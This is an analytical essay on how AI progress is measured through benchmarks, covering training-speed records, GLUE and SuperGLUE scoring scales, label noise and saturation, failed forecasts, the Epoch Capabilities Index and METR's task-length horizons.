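| DAWNBench's first entry (October 2017) | 2 min 43 s (DAWNBench, May 2019) | 5,500 | 19 | 1.5 months |
| Facebook's one-hour run (June 2017) | 76.9 seconds (MLPerf, July 2019) | 47 | 25 | 4.5 months |

The largest speed-up is more than 100 times the smallest, but the halving times differ by only a factor of three. The AI Index's wrong start date makes progress look slower because it spreads about the same gain over six more months.

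The 5,500-fold gain is a poor estimate of how fast the field moved, even though it looks like the most careful comparison because both runs come from one benchmark and had the same target. For their first entries, the organisers ran standard open-source programs on a single server, and other developers were already much faster. Four months earlier, Facebook had trained the same kind of network in an hour, and NVIDIA says that one of its servers could do it in eight hours in the spring of 2017. Much of the early gain on DAWNBench came from entrants matching speeds that the best laboratories could already reach.

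Facebook's run is a better starting point because it was close to the best available at the time and reached about the accuracy that MLPerf later required. Measured from that run, the speed-up is 47-fold, though the two results still used different rules for when to start the clock.

Using only MLPerf results removes some of these problems. By 2021 the AI Index had switched to such a series, in which the best training time fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, an eightfold gain in 19 months. The overall figure doesn't show how much progress slowed during that period. The record became 4.8 times as fast in the first seven months and only 1.6 times as fast in the next twelve. The winning system also grew from 640 chips to 4,096, and the chips changed from GPUs to TPUs.

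The rules also changed between rounds. Kumar and colleagues explain that the 2019 round began allowing an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) suited to very large batches and gave large systems extra time to start up. They also trained the network in 67.1 seconds on the same machine, 13% faster than their official entry, by using a momentum setting that the closed division did not permit. If the organisers had allowed that setting, there would have been a new record without any technical improvement.

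### Points, errors and log-odds

GLUE's scoring rule stayed the same through 2018 and 2019, so the main difficulty in comparing gains on it is the scale. The best score rose from 70.0 for the first baseline to 80.5 for BERT and then to 87.6 for MT-DNN. The first gain was 10.5 points and the second was 7.1, so progress seems to have slowed when measured in points.

Another way to measure the same gains is by how far each score falls short of a perfect 100. The first baseline fell short by 30 points, BERT by 19.5 and MT-DNN by 12.4. BERT removed 35% of the baseline's shortfall and MT-DNN removed 36% of BERT's, so the two steps were about equal by this measure.

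A third scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. For a score *s* out of 100,

*log-odds = ln(s / (100 − s))*

This gives 0.85 for the first baseline, 1.42 for BERT and 1.96 for MT-DNN, so the gains are 0.57 and 0.54. The table adds the later rise to DeBERTa's 90.8, which was on the leaderboard by May 2021, and shows the rate per month in brackets. Months are counted from GLUE's release in May 2018.

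| Step | Months | Points | Shortfall removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline to BERT | 5 | 10.5 (2.1) | 35% (8.3%) | 0.57 (0.11) |
| BERT to MT-DNN | 8 | 7.1 (0.9) | 36% (5.5%) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| MT-DNN to DeBERTa | up to 23 | 3.2 (0.1) | 26% (1.3%) | 0.33 (0.01) |

After MT-DNN, progress slowed sharply on all three scales. The monthly rate fell by 58% in points, 41% in log-odds and about a third in shortfall removed. Whether the second step was smaller than the first depends on the scale, but the rate fell on all of them because the second step took eight months instead of five.

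Points measure extra correct answers, so they suit someone who benefits equally from each one. The shortfall matters more when people have to find and fix mistakes, since going from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes. Log-odds are justified by a model in which a system with skill *a* answers an item of difficulty *d* correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)). The log-odds of a correct answer are then *a* − *d*, so on a test of equally difficult items, the same gain in skill always adds the same amount to the log-odds. Models that put many benchmarks on one scale build on this idea.

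GLUE does not fit that theory well. Its items vary in difficulty, and its score averages accuracies, F1 scores and correlations rather than giving the share of correct answers. Converting each of the nine task scores to log-odds before averaging them, rather than converting their average, also raises BERT's gain over the first baseline from 0.57 to 0.67.

The calculation also assumes that a perfect system would score 100. If wrong labels and unanswerable items capped scores at 95, the shortfalls would be 25, 14.5 and 7.4. BERT would then have removed 42% of the shortfall and MT-DNN 49% of what remained, so MT-DNN's step would have been larger. Nobody knows GLUE's true maximum, so nobody can say which step removed the larger share.

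Choosing a scale requires deciding how much a gain is worth, and to whom. The scores alone can't determine the choice, because any formula that always rises with the score ranks the systems in the same order as the leaderboard.

Percentage growth of the score is probably the least useful scale, because a score that starts near zero can grow by a huge percentage after a modest number of additional correct answers. In 2021 the AI Index described progress on ActivityNet, a test of finding and naming activities in long videos, as growth of 140% in five years. The best score had reached 42.8%, so it must have started near 18% and risen 25 points, or 30% of the gap between the starting score and 100%. Measured as percentage growth, GLUE's rise from 70.0 to 80.5 would be only 15%.

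### Wrong labels and small test sets

Wrong labels limit how high an accurate system can score, and they also compress the differences below that limit. Take a yes-or-no task in which a share *e* of the official labels is wrong, at random. A system that gives the true answer with probability *a* scores

*measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)*

because it gains credit for its mistakes on the mislabelled items. With 5% wrong labels, a perfect system scores 95%. An improvement in true accuracy from 90% to 95% appears as a rise from 86% to 90.5%, a tenth smaller than it should be. A system could score above 95% only by learning to reproduce the labellers' mistakes, so the last few points on such a test may be evidence of the wrong skill.

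Faults like these are common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found documented quality problems in 40. These problems include leaked test items, ambiguous questions and unbalanced data as well as wrong answers, so the count does not show how many benchmarks have a serious labelling problem. The paper also cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming problems from real software projects. The audit found that many of the problems models often failed had automatic tests that rejected working solutions. A plateau on that benchmark could therefore reflect faulty tests rather than the limits of the models.

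Small test sets cause a different problem, which is chance. If a system answers a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen items correctly, its 95% margin of error is about

*1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)*

At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is 4.9 points on WNLI's 146 items, 1.1 points on RTE's 3,000 and 0.3 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. For the overall GLUE score, a rough calculation gives a margin of 0.8 points, most of it from WNLI and CoLA.

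The rise from 70.0 to 87.6 is far outside that margin. The difference between log-odds steps of 0.57 and 0.54 is within it, so it is not evidence that progress slowed. Comparisons between two systems are somewhat more precise than their separate margins suggest, because both answer the same items and an easy selection raises both scores.

Chance makes gains harder to detect as scores approach 100%. On a test of 1,000 items, a system that improves from 70% to 85% halves its errors, and the gain is about five times the margin of error at the starting score. Improving from 99% to 99.5% also halves the errors, but the half-point gain is smaller than the margin of error, which is 0.6 points. If each halving is considered equally important, the benchmark will eventually be unable to detect improvements that matter as much as earlier ones.

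### When a benchmark stops separating systems

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close together, usually near the maximum, that the scores no longer distinguish them. GLUE was nearly saturated little more than a year after its release, when Wang and colleagues replaced it with SuperGLUE.

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how widespread the problem is. They started from 61 documents in which large AI developers had reported test results between January 2022 and November 2025, added benchmarks from widely cited papers, and kept those with enough public results. For each one they compared the best score *s*₁ with the fifth-best *s*₅, both as shares between 0 and 1. On a test with *n* items, they calculated

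*SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / √n)*

*R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)*

*saturation index = exp(−R²)*

*R* compares the gap between the systems with the noise expected in that gap. If the gap is small, *R* is near 0 and the index is near 1. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 with very high saturation.

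The formula uses √*n* where the ordinary standard error has *n*. The researchers chose this to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, but it changes the index a lot. Suppose the top system scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test of 10,000 items. The formula treats the test as if it had 100 items, and the index is 0.78, which is high. With the ordinary standard error, the index would be practically zero, because 10,000 items are enough to distinguish 92% from 90%.

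Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice and found that benchmarks kept roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, though most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. Their ranking is therefore more dependable than their finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

The index has another problem because the researchers rarely know a benchmark's true ceiling. Their definition requires the best systems to be both close together and near that ceiling, and they call it stagnation when the systems are only close together. The index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best system is always at it. Five systems that all score about 30% would get a high index, even though most of the task remains unsolved. The researchers acknowledge this and note that a new kind of model can make such a benchmark useful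 again.

The evidence on what causes saturation is mixed. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose with age, but the rise was not statistically significant on its own. When the researchers analysed all the properties together, age was one of the two most consistent predictors. The other was test set size, with larger sets less saturated. This partly follows from how the index is defined, because the same gap between systems gives a lower index when *n* is larger. Larger test sets are still a good choice for benchmark designers because more items reduce noise.

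Neither keeping the test answers private nor asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice seemed to reduce saturation. The evidence on private answers is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them private. The evidence on answer format is stronger because the two groups had 28 and 31 benchmarks and did not differ significantly in age. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

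Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers publish margins of error, refresh the test items and decide in advance when to retire a benchmark. They also point out that saturation can be a good sign. If a test is valid and its labels are sound, systems that all score near the top have learned the task.

The AI Index drew similar conclusions from its own graphs. In 2021 it reported that performance was "starting to flatten" on some of the largest image benchmarks and that researchers needed harder ones. It listed three variants of ImageNet, one each for confusing photographs, corrupted images and drawings, but planned to wait a couple of years for enough results to plot. For language, it said that technical advances had begun to outpace the tests. It had replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE in its graphs and already expected that SuperGLUE might need replacing too.

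### Forecasting SuperGLUE

If a curve's past speed is a good guide to AI progress, it should help people predict the next part of the curve. The AI Index arranged a test of this in 2019 with Metaculus, a website that collects public forecasts, by asking whether a single language model would score at least 90 on SuperGLUE by May 2020. When the Index went to press, people had made 127 predictions, and the median probability was 90%.

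The forecast seemed safe because SuperGLUE scores had risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in May 2019, the best version of BERT scored 71.5. Within five months, Google's T5 had reached 88.9, a gain of about 3.5 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 1.1 points needed to reach 90 would have taken about ten days. Extrapolating in log-odds, which allows for slower gains near the maximum score, would have added less than a week.

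Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019) resolved as "No" because no model reached 90 in time. The community forecast was 85%, from 74 forecasters. The AI Index's graph shows a new record in January 2020 and then none until December. The best score first passed 90 in January 2021, about eight months after the deadline.

Events with an 85% chance fail to happen 15% of the time, so one miss does not prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated. But there were reasons to distrust the steep curve. When a benchmark is new, developers can raise the record by applying methods they already have or are about to finish. The AI Index had noted that progress was even faster on SQuAD 2.0, a harder version of the question-answering test, than on the original. Systems took ten months to outscore people on the new version, compared with 25 on the old one.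 But SQuAD 2.0 appeared in 2018, when developers could use what they had learned on the first version, and BERT arrived five months later. The early gains on SuperGLUE probably came from a similar backlog of methods as well as from new research.

The target was also close to the likely ceiling. People had scored 89.8 on SuperGLUE, and some of its labels are wrong or disputed, so the last point could be much harder to gain than the ones before it. When scores are this close to the ceiling, a small error in estimating the ceiling greatly changes a forecast.

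Developers' attention may also have shifted. In mid-2020, while the SuperGLUE record stood still, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. It could perform many tasks after seeing only a few examples, or none, which its much smaller predecessor mostly could not do. The AI Index notes that GPT-3 beat specially trained systems on some tasks but not on SuperGLUE, so the record did not reflect the most important change in language models that year. A flat stretch in the scores is weak evidence that AI has stalled, and a steep one is equally weak evidence that rapid progress will continue.

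Later forecasts erred in the other direction. In August 2020, after more than half a year without a new record, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*. Their median answer was 11 March 2021, ten weeks after the question actually resolved on 30 December 2020. DeBERTa and a Google system called T5 + Meena had both passed the human baseline by early January, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*.

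Forecasting became easy once the curve had flattened near the top. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14* (2020), 71 forecasters expected 90.5, and the result was 90.4. The question stayed open until February 2021, so they could already see a score of 90.3 and only had to predict almost no change. These three questions are too few to generalize from, but the pattern is what we would expect if forecasters gave too much weight to the most recent part of the curve.

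### Benchmarks that nobody plots

The curves in an annual report are a biased sample, because developers compete on tests where they can make progress, and designers look for tasks that current systems fail but may soon learn. In 2019, the AI Index asked how to measure "tasks where we're making no progress", and noted that many measures exist because developers can already build systems that solve at least part of the task.

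This selection makes progress look faster than it is on average, even if every graph is accurate. Suppose that skill on every task rises steadily by 0.1 log-odds a month. If the share of correct answers is *p*, it then rises at a rate of

*0.1 × p(1 − p)* per month

This is 2.5 percentage points a month at 50% accuracy and just under half a point at 5% or 95%. A report that adds benchmarks once systems begin to do well on them and drops them when scores level off mainly shows the middle of the curve, which is about five times as steep as the parts near either end.

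Omniglot uses handwritten characters from many alphabets to test whether a system can learn a new concept from very little data. Its five tasks include recognising a character after a single example, drawing new examples and inventing new characters. The AI Index reported notable progress on the recognition task over three years but less on the other four. Brenden Lake, who created the challenge, told the Index that it had no official leaderboard and that no single number could sum up progress on it. Its results therefore cannot be plotted as a curve like GLUE's, which makes them easy to overlook, but slow progress on learning from few examples was relevant to any claim about AI in general.

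Robotics was missing from the graphs because the field had few standard measures. In its 2021 chapter on computer vision, the AI Index described systems that move through simulated homes and handle objects there, but it listed the available simulators instead of plotting results. The graphs therefore gave no evidence of how quickly these abilities were improving.

Akhtar and colleagues face the same problem in their study of saturation. They kept benchmarks from developers' reports only if they appeared in at least five reports, to be sure that they were in real use. This would usually exclude a test that developers tried once and abandoned, whether because it was faulty or because their models did badly.

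Publishing the slowest results alongside the fastest reduces the bias. The AI Index did this for ActivityNet by listing the activities that were hardest for systems to locate in a video. Drinking coffee was the hardest in both 2019 and 2020. Among the ten hardest, rock-paper-scissors improved the most, from 6.6% to 15.2%, a relative gain of 129%.

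## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

ImageNet and GLUE each cover a narrow kind of task, and their curves flattened as the best systems neared the top. To measure AI capability more broadly, researchers need many more tasks and a way to put tests from different years on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical method for this. Three of its five authors work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. The other two work at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study and whose own models appear on the scale.

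### Capability, difficulty and slope

The method resembles item response theory, the family of exam models behind the log-odds scale, but works with whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho and colleagues give each AI model one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. As capability rises, the score follows an S-shaped curve from near 0% to near 100%, and the slope determines how quickly it rises. If the slope is steep, a small gain in capability takes models from failing most items to solving most of them, so the benchmark is useful only briefly. The formula does not include release dates or training compute, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

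A small invented example shows how two models that never took the same test can be compared through a third that took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | not tested |
| Middle | 90% | 20% |
| New | not tested | 50% |

Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that the easy test has a difficulty of 0. The log-odds of a score then equal capability minus difficulty, which gives

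- Old's capability: ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41
- Middle's capability: ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20
- the hard test's difficulty: 2.20 − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = 3.58
- New's capability: 3.58, because it scored 50% on the hard test

New is therefore 3.18 units ahead of Old. The formula also predicts the missing scores, 97% for New on the easy test and 4% for Old on the hard one.

The comparison depends heavily on Middle's scores. If Middle had scored 95% on the easy test instead of 90%, the gap between Old and New would be 3.93 units, almost a quarter larger, even though Old's and New's scores were the same. The example also assumes the hard test's slope is known. Four scores are not enough to work it out, because there are five unknowns: the three models' capabilities and the hard test's difficulty and slope. A second model that took both tests would add two scores and one unknown, which would be just enough.

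### The models and benchmarks

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They included only models with scores on at least four of the benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would give 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths are missing. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and took the other results from outside sources, where the test conditions vary.

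The benchmarks include SuperGLUE but not GLUE or ImageNet. The oldest is LAMBADA, a 2016 test of predicting the last word of a passage. The newer ones include FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer. A few use images or video, and none involves a physical robot. The main analysis covers only data from 2023 onwards, so BERT and the other systems that competed on GLUE are not on the scale.

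A computer program then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The typical error is about 10 percentage points. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explain an average of 81% of the variation between models.

### The estimated pace of progress

On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5, in its strongest setting, has 2.65. Ho and colleagues estimate that, among models that were the best at release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Combining the capabilities with estimates of training compute, they find that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, though the estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

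To see how much the pace depended on the choice of benchmarks, they dropped some at random and repeated the calculation 100 times. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how the pace would change if Epoch's collection included kinds of task that it lacks.

Developers may also prepare their models for the benchmarks whose results they report, so Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported with benchmarks that none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, or about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference of that size, so the result is not statistically significant. But with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

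The scale has worked reasonably well for forecasting so far. A straight line fitted to the leading models' scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated scores over the following year. Harder benchmarks join the scale as models approach the maximum score on older ones, so it avoids the slowdown near the top of a single test that the SuperGLUE forecasters failed to anticipate. Ho and colleagues extend the line to about 4.4 units in October 2028 but call this forecast naive, because growth in compute may slow and AI systems may speed up research.

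### Detecting an acceleration

Some researchers expect progress to speed up sharply once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Single benchmarks are poor at revealing such a change. Models could approach the maximum score on several benchmarks in quick succession because they had begun to improve faster, or because the benchmarks happened to be of similar difficulty.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial scores for models that begin to improve twice as fast at a chosen date. They fitted the scale to these scores, drew a line with one bend through the leading models, and counted an acceleration if the line was sufficiently steeper after the bend. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

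The method also raised many false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught all of them, it would raise 10 true alarms and 34 false ones in 100 periods. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag periods for closer study.

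In the real data, the line's slope rises in April 2024 from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. This is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the factor of 2 that the researchers required to count it as a detected acceleration. A separate measure by the research organisation METR, described below, provides better support for an acceleration, because it uses different tasks and also suggests faster progress from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates METR's acceleration to October 2024 and puts it at 40%.

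Both groups connect the change with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The dates fit only loosely, because OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, about five months after the change. Either something else had already sped up progress, or the method cannot date a change to within a few months.

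### The Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses more convenient units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In June 2026, the index used 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's staff explained in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that these include old ones such as WinoGrande and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The best models no longer differ much on these old tests, but without them little would connect the weaker models of earlier years to the scale.

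The score is easier to understand through the benchmark results it predicts. A table accompanying Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini, in its medium setting, with an ECI of 142. The model solved 78% of the problems in a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier and 19% of those in FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, an even smaller model with an ECI of 139, solved 8% of the FrontierMath problems. A three-point gap in ECI can therefore mean more than double the score on a hard test, but little change on a very easy one.

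In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's scale with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Another Epoch page from the same month lists Astra at 167. Small discrepancies like this are normal because Epoch recalculates the whole scale when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

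Astra came out about 13 months after GPT-5, so the record rose by roughly 15 points a year between the two. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. In its earlier analysis of the 2024 acceleration, it estimated about 15 points a year from April 2024 onwards. On this index, progress sped up in 2024 and has kept roughly the same pace since. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models, so 166 is probably no longer the record.

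The uncertainty is large compared with the gaps between the leaders. In Epoch's earlier table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That width of almost seven points equals about half a year of progress. Epoch has since changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. If the intervals were still nearly as wide, a two-point lead would be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

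### What the scale depends on

The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave every predicted score the same, and so would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a large collection of pronoun puzzles like those in GLUE's WNLI task, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Choosing another benchmark changed the results only slightly.

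As a result, nobody can say that a model with an ECI of 160 is a certain percentage more capable than one with 120. Differences are easier to interpret, and Epoch AI writes that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This follows from the S-shaped curve, which treats equal gains in log-odds on a benchmark as equal gains in capability. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines that stop at 0% and 100%, which treat equal gains in percentage points as equal. These fitted the scores about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. The fits therefore don't establish whether percentage points or log-odds measure gains better, although joining many tests makes the choice less important than it was for GLUE alone.

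The choice of benchmarks matters more. If Epoch split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, that benchmark would count almost twice as much, even though its questions and answers were the same. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's overall score because developers often do not publish results for individual questions. They acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and covers far less than the full range of useful work.

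Faults in the individual tests, such as wrong labels, carry over to the combined scale too. The basic formula assumes that scores range from 0% to 100%, although guessing earns 25% on questions with four options. The difficulty of the newest tests is especially hard to estimate because few models have done well on them. Most of their scores are on the flat lower part of the curve, where large differences in difficulty produce almost the same score. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates of these tests' difficulty are too high.

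Two versions of an index can use the same formula and still have different scales if too few models have results on both sets of benchmarks. Anthropic adapted Epoch's program for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes, explains that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because few models have results on both Anthropic's private tests and Epoch's public ones.

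### Whether abilities rise together

Giving each model a single number makes sense only if models that are better at one task are usually better at the others. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. He attributed this to a general intelligence, which he called *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a person taking a set of tests.

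Krakauer measured the pattern with the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, this component's share of the variation is

*share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K*

Krakauer used five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For the 19 models with scores on all five, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores. That figure would be 20% if the tests were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. In studies of people, it is typically between 40% and 60%.

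Part of the 90% reflects improvement over time. Later models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers several years. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's average rise over time, the average correlation was still 0.71, but the share described by a single number fell to 77%.

#### The evidence for a decline

The "fall" in the paper's title is in the share of variation explained by the first component, which was 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer concludes that models became less alike as developers began to specialise, for example by training some models especially for programming.

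The evidence for this is thin, because each period contains only seven models. The first period is also about twice as long as the second, so it retains more of the shared improvement over time. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, which left the later models less room to differ on the easier tests. Either effect could lower the share even if developers had not specialised. Krakauer tested for a change over time, but he used samples that grew by one model at a time and so shared nearly all their data, a weakness he points out himself.

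For the period after September 2024, Krakauer reports a share of 64% on four benchmarks. This figure is based on four models, too few for a significance test. In every sample large enough to test, the first component was clearly stronger than chance would produce, but the second was not. He therefore presents the second dimension as a tentative finding that needs more data.

He also argues that, apart from the general factor, models trade one skill off against another. After he removed the first component, the five benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.24. But the calculation almost guarantees a value near −0.25. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others.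 With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of −1/4.

The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53). This suggests that models have different profiles, although 19 models is a small sample.

#### Specialised models

Epoch's data also contain signs of specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their capability on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, which found that two components explain most of the variation. One is general capability, and the other is what Burnham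 calls "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

Epoch now publishes separate indexes for some fields. A model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall ECI of 170. Lee reports that Astra has 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. A customer who wants a program written could therefore reasonably prefer Claude Fable 5.1, although it is second overall. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores is equivalent to about five months of progress at the current rate.

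A single score is more useful for measuring change over several years than for ranking models released in the same month. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are about 40 points apart, and no plausible choice of benchmarks would reverse their order, but the order of Astra and Fable depends on the task.

The index can also miss qualities that few benchmarks test. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's next model, the blogger thezvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, but understanding what the user wants matters in almost any use of AI, and better averaging cannot add it to the index if the benchmarks don't measure it.

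### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR measures progress in a unit that people can understand without knowing the tests. It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve for each model:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))*

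Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with human working time in place of difficulty. METR can measure working time directly by timing people, while Ho and colleagues have to infer difficulty from the scores of other models.

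The two measures agree fairly well. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, capability explained 85% of the variation. Single benchmarks usually explained less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. According to Epoch AI, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

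METR's measure is narrower than the ECI, because most of the tasks involve software. A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace a person for two hours, since it fails half of the tasks of that length. The measure is also expensive, because METR has to find or write long tasks and pay skilled people to do them, while Epoch can combine existing results.

METR's shortage of long tasks became a serious limitation in 2026. In its January table, GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes. By May, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Astra is 16 ECI points above GPT-5. If five points still correspond to one doubling, Astra's horizon would be a little over 30 hours, but METR would need new, longer tasks to check that.
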